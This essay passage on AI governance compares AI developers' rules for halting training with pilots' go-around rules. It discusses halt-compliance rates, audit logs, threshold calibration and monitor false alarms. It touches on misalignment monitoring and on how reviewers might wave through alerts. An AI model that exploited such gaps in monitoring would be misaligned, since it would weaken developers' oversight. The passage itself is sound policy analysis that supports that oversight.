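Suppose a developer tests 200 checkpoints in a year. Eight of them, or 4 percent, exceed a threshold that requires a halt, and the developer halts once. Flight Safety Foundation describes the same percentage of approaches as unstable.

The compliance rate is one in eight, or 12.5 percent. The developer could truthfully announce that it had halted training as its rules required, and nobody outside the company would know about the other seven cases.

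Eight cases are too few to show much about the developer's habits. The compliance rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to just over 50 percent. Even a company that halted 3 percent of the time would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one halt in eight cases. Examining each of the seven cases in which the developer continued is more informative, if the log records enough about them.

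| What the log should contain | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The threshold and test method, dated before the result | Whether someone changed the rule afterwards |
| The score, its margin of error and any repeat tests | Whether the checkpoint was really over the threshold |
| When the result was ready and when someone read it | Whether people continued knowingly or hadn't noticed |
| The evaluators' recommendation and the name of the decision-maker | Whether someone overruled a call to halt |
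| The decision and its reason, written at the time | Whether the reason concerned safety or the schedule |
| Any added safeguards, and when they took effect | Whether the rule allowed work to continue |
| A later danger rating by outside reviewers who don't know the decision | Whether the threshold marks real danger |

The last entry is the most useful for telling a bad threshold from bad compliance. Suppose the reviewers rate the halted checkpoint and one of the seven that continued as dangerous. The developer then stopped one of two dangerous cases, and the six checkpoints not rated dangerous suggest that the threshold is too low. If the reviewers instead rate the halted checkpoint and six of the seven others as dangerous, the developer stopped one of seven dangerous cases, and the main problem is compliance.

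In both cases the developer broke its written rule seven times. If the threshold is too low, the developer should change it openly before the next test and keep reporting results under the old threshold for a while. Otherwise, it could lift compliance from 12.5 to 50 percent just by raising the threshold until only two of the eight checkpoints exceeded it.

The reviewers should also rate a random sample of the 192 checkpoints that stayed under the threshold. If they find two dangerous ones in a sample of 20, the full set probably contains about 19. Even perfect compliance with the halt rule wouldn't stop those, because a threshold can be too lenient for some checkpoints as well as too strict for others.

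Developers may be reluctant to publish a record like this, because a log of seven ignored triggers would be useful to anyone suing the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on aviation, nuclear energy, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces responsible developers' exposure to lawsuits, which may be true of those that follow their rules. An outside body could lower the legal risk by publishing combined figures for several developers, as IATA does for unstable approaches. Combined figures would also give a more reliable rate than eight cases can.

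### How an AI halt differs from a go-around

| | Go-around | AI halt | Effect on compliance with AI halt rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Minutes and some fuel | Up to several weeks | Less likely |
| Frequency | Daily across the industry | Rare, at least for large runs | Unclear |
| Trigger | Numerical limits | Often disputed evaluations | Less likely |
| Records | Flight recorder | Developer's own logs | Less likely |
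| Exposure to danger | Pilots are on board | Others may be harmed first | Less likely |
| Decision-maker | Two pilots with under a minute | Often executives with hours or days | Unclear |
| Competitors | Gain almost nothing | May catch up | Less likely |

Cost is an obvious obstacle to halting. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer can reduce the cost by reassigning staff. During its six-week delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and continued smaller-scale research, according to UA.News. Such measures make a halt easier to accept, but less of the work stops.

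Rare halt triggers could make compliance either more or less likely. People get little practice at halting, but they also have fewer chances to learn that ignoring a trigger does no visible harm. So the first few models to reach OpenAI's Critical level may get more serious attention than an ordinary unstable approach. Alerts about individual jobs are probably much more common, and staff could quickly get used to them.

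Disputed evaluations give people who want to continue something to argue about, such as whether a test measured the right capability.

Pilots rarely go around after unstable approaches, even though their flights are independently recorded and they share the danger with their passengers. These conditions have therefore helped compliance less than one might expect, and their absence may not lower compliance at AI developers by much. But without independent records, nobody outside a company could find out whether it followed its halt rules.

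Executives have more time than pilots and can ask for advice, which should help. But they are also responsible for the revenue a halt would cost, and extra time doesn't guarantee a prompt decision, as the September run showed.

Competition is probably the largest difference. When OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), but agreement may be hard to reach.

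Airlines hardly face this problem, yet Blajev and Curtis still thought the culture would change more easily if the whole industry moved together. Amodei now argues that only a law can make AI developers comply widely. But competition is a much better argument against a long halt than a short one. A rival gains little when a developer pauses one run for an hour, so competition doesn't excuse breaking the 30-minute rule.

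### Would frequent false halts discredit the rule?

If a rule keeps stopping harmless work, the people who apply it may lose faith in it. Blajev and Curtis have the same worry about the stabilized approach criteria. False alarms will happen. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, acknowledges that the company's monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

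But pilots make too few unnecessary go-arounds for these to be the main reason they ignore the rule. If they have learned from experience to distrust the criteria, they learned it mostly by breaking a limit and landing safely. An AI developer that keeps an oversensitive trigger and ignores it could therefore discredit its halt rule without ever halting unnecessarily.

The damage from a false halt also depends on its length. One six-week delay loses as much time as about 1,000 one-hour pauses. This favors a short automatic pause at the first sign of trouble, followed by a longer halt only if reviewers can't rule the problem out. OpenAI's August rule partly does this, but it lets the activity continue during the 30-minute review. Pausing first would remove the pressure to decide while the model is still running.

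Even with short pauses, reviewers may start clearing every alert without looking closely if 95 of every 100 are false. The developer could add realistic test alerts whose correct answer it knows and count how many the reviewers wrongly clear. If reviewers wrongly clear many of them, the developer needs a more accurate monitor or more careful reviewers. If they catch nearly all of them and most alerts are still false, the developer has good reason to raise the trigger threshold.
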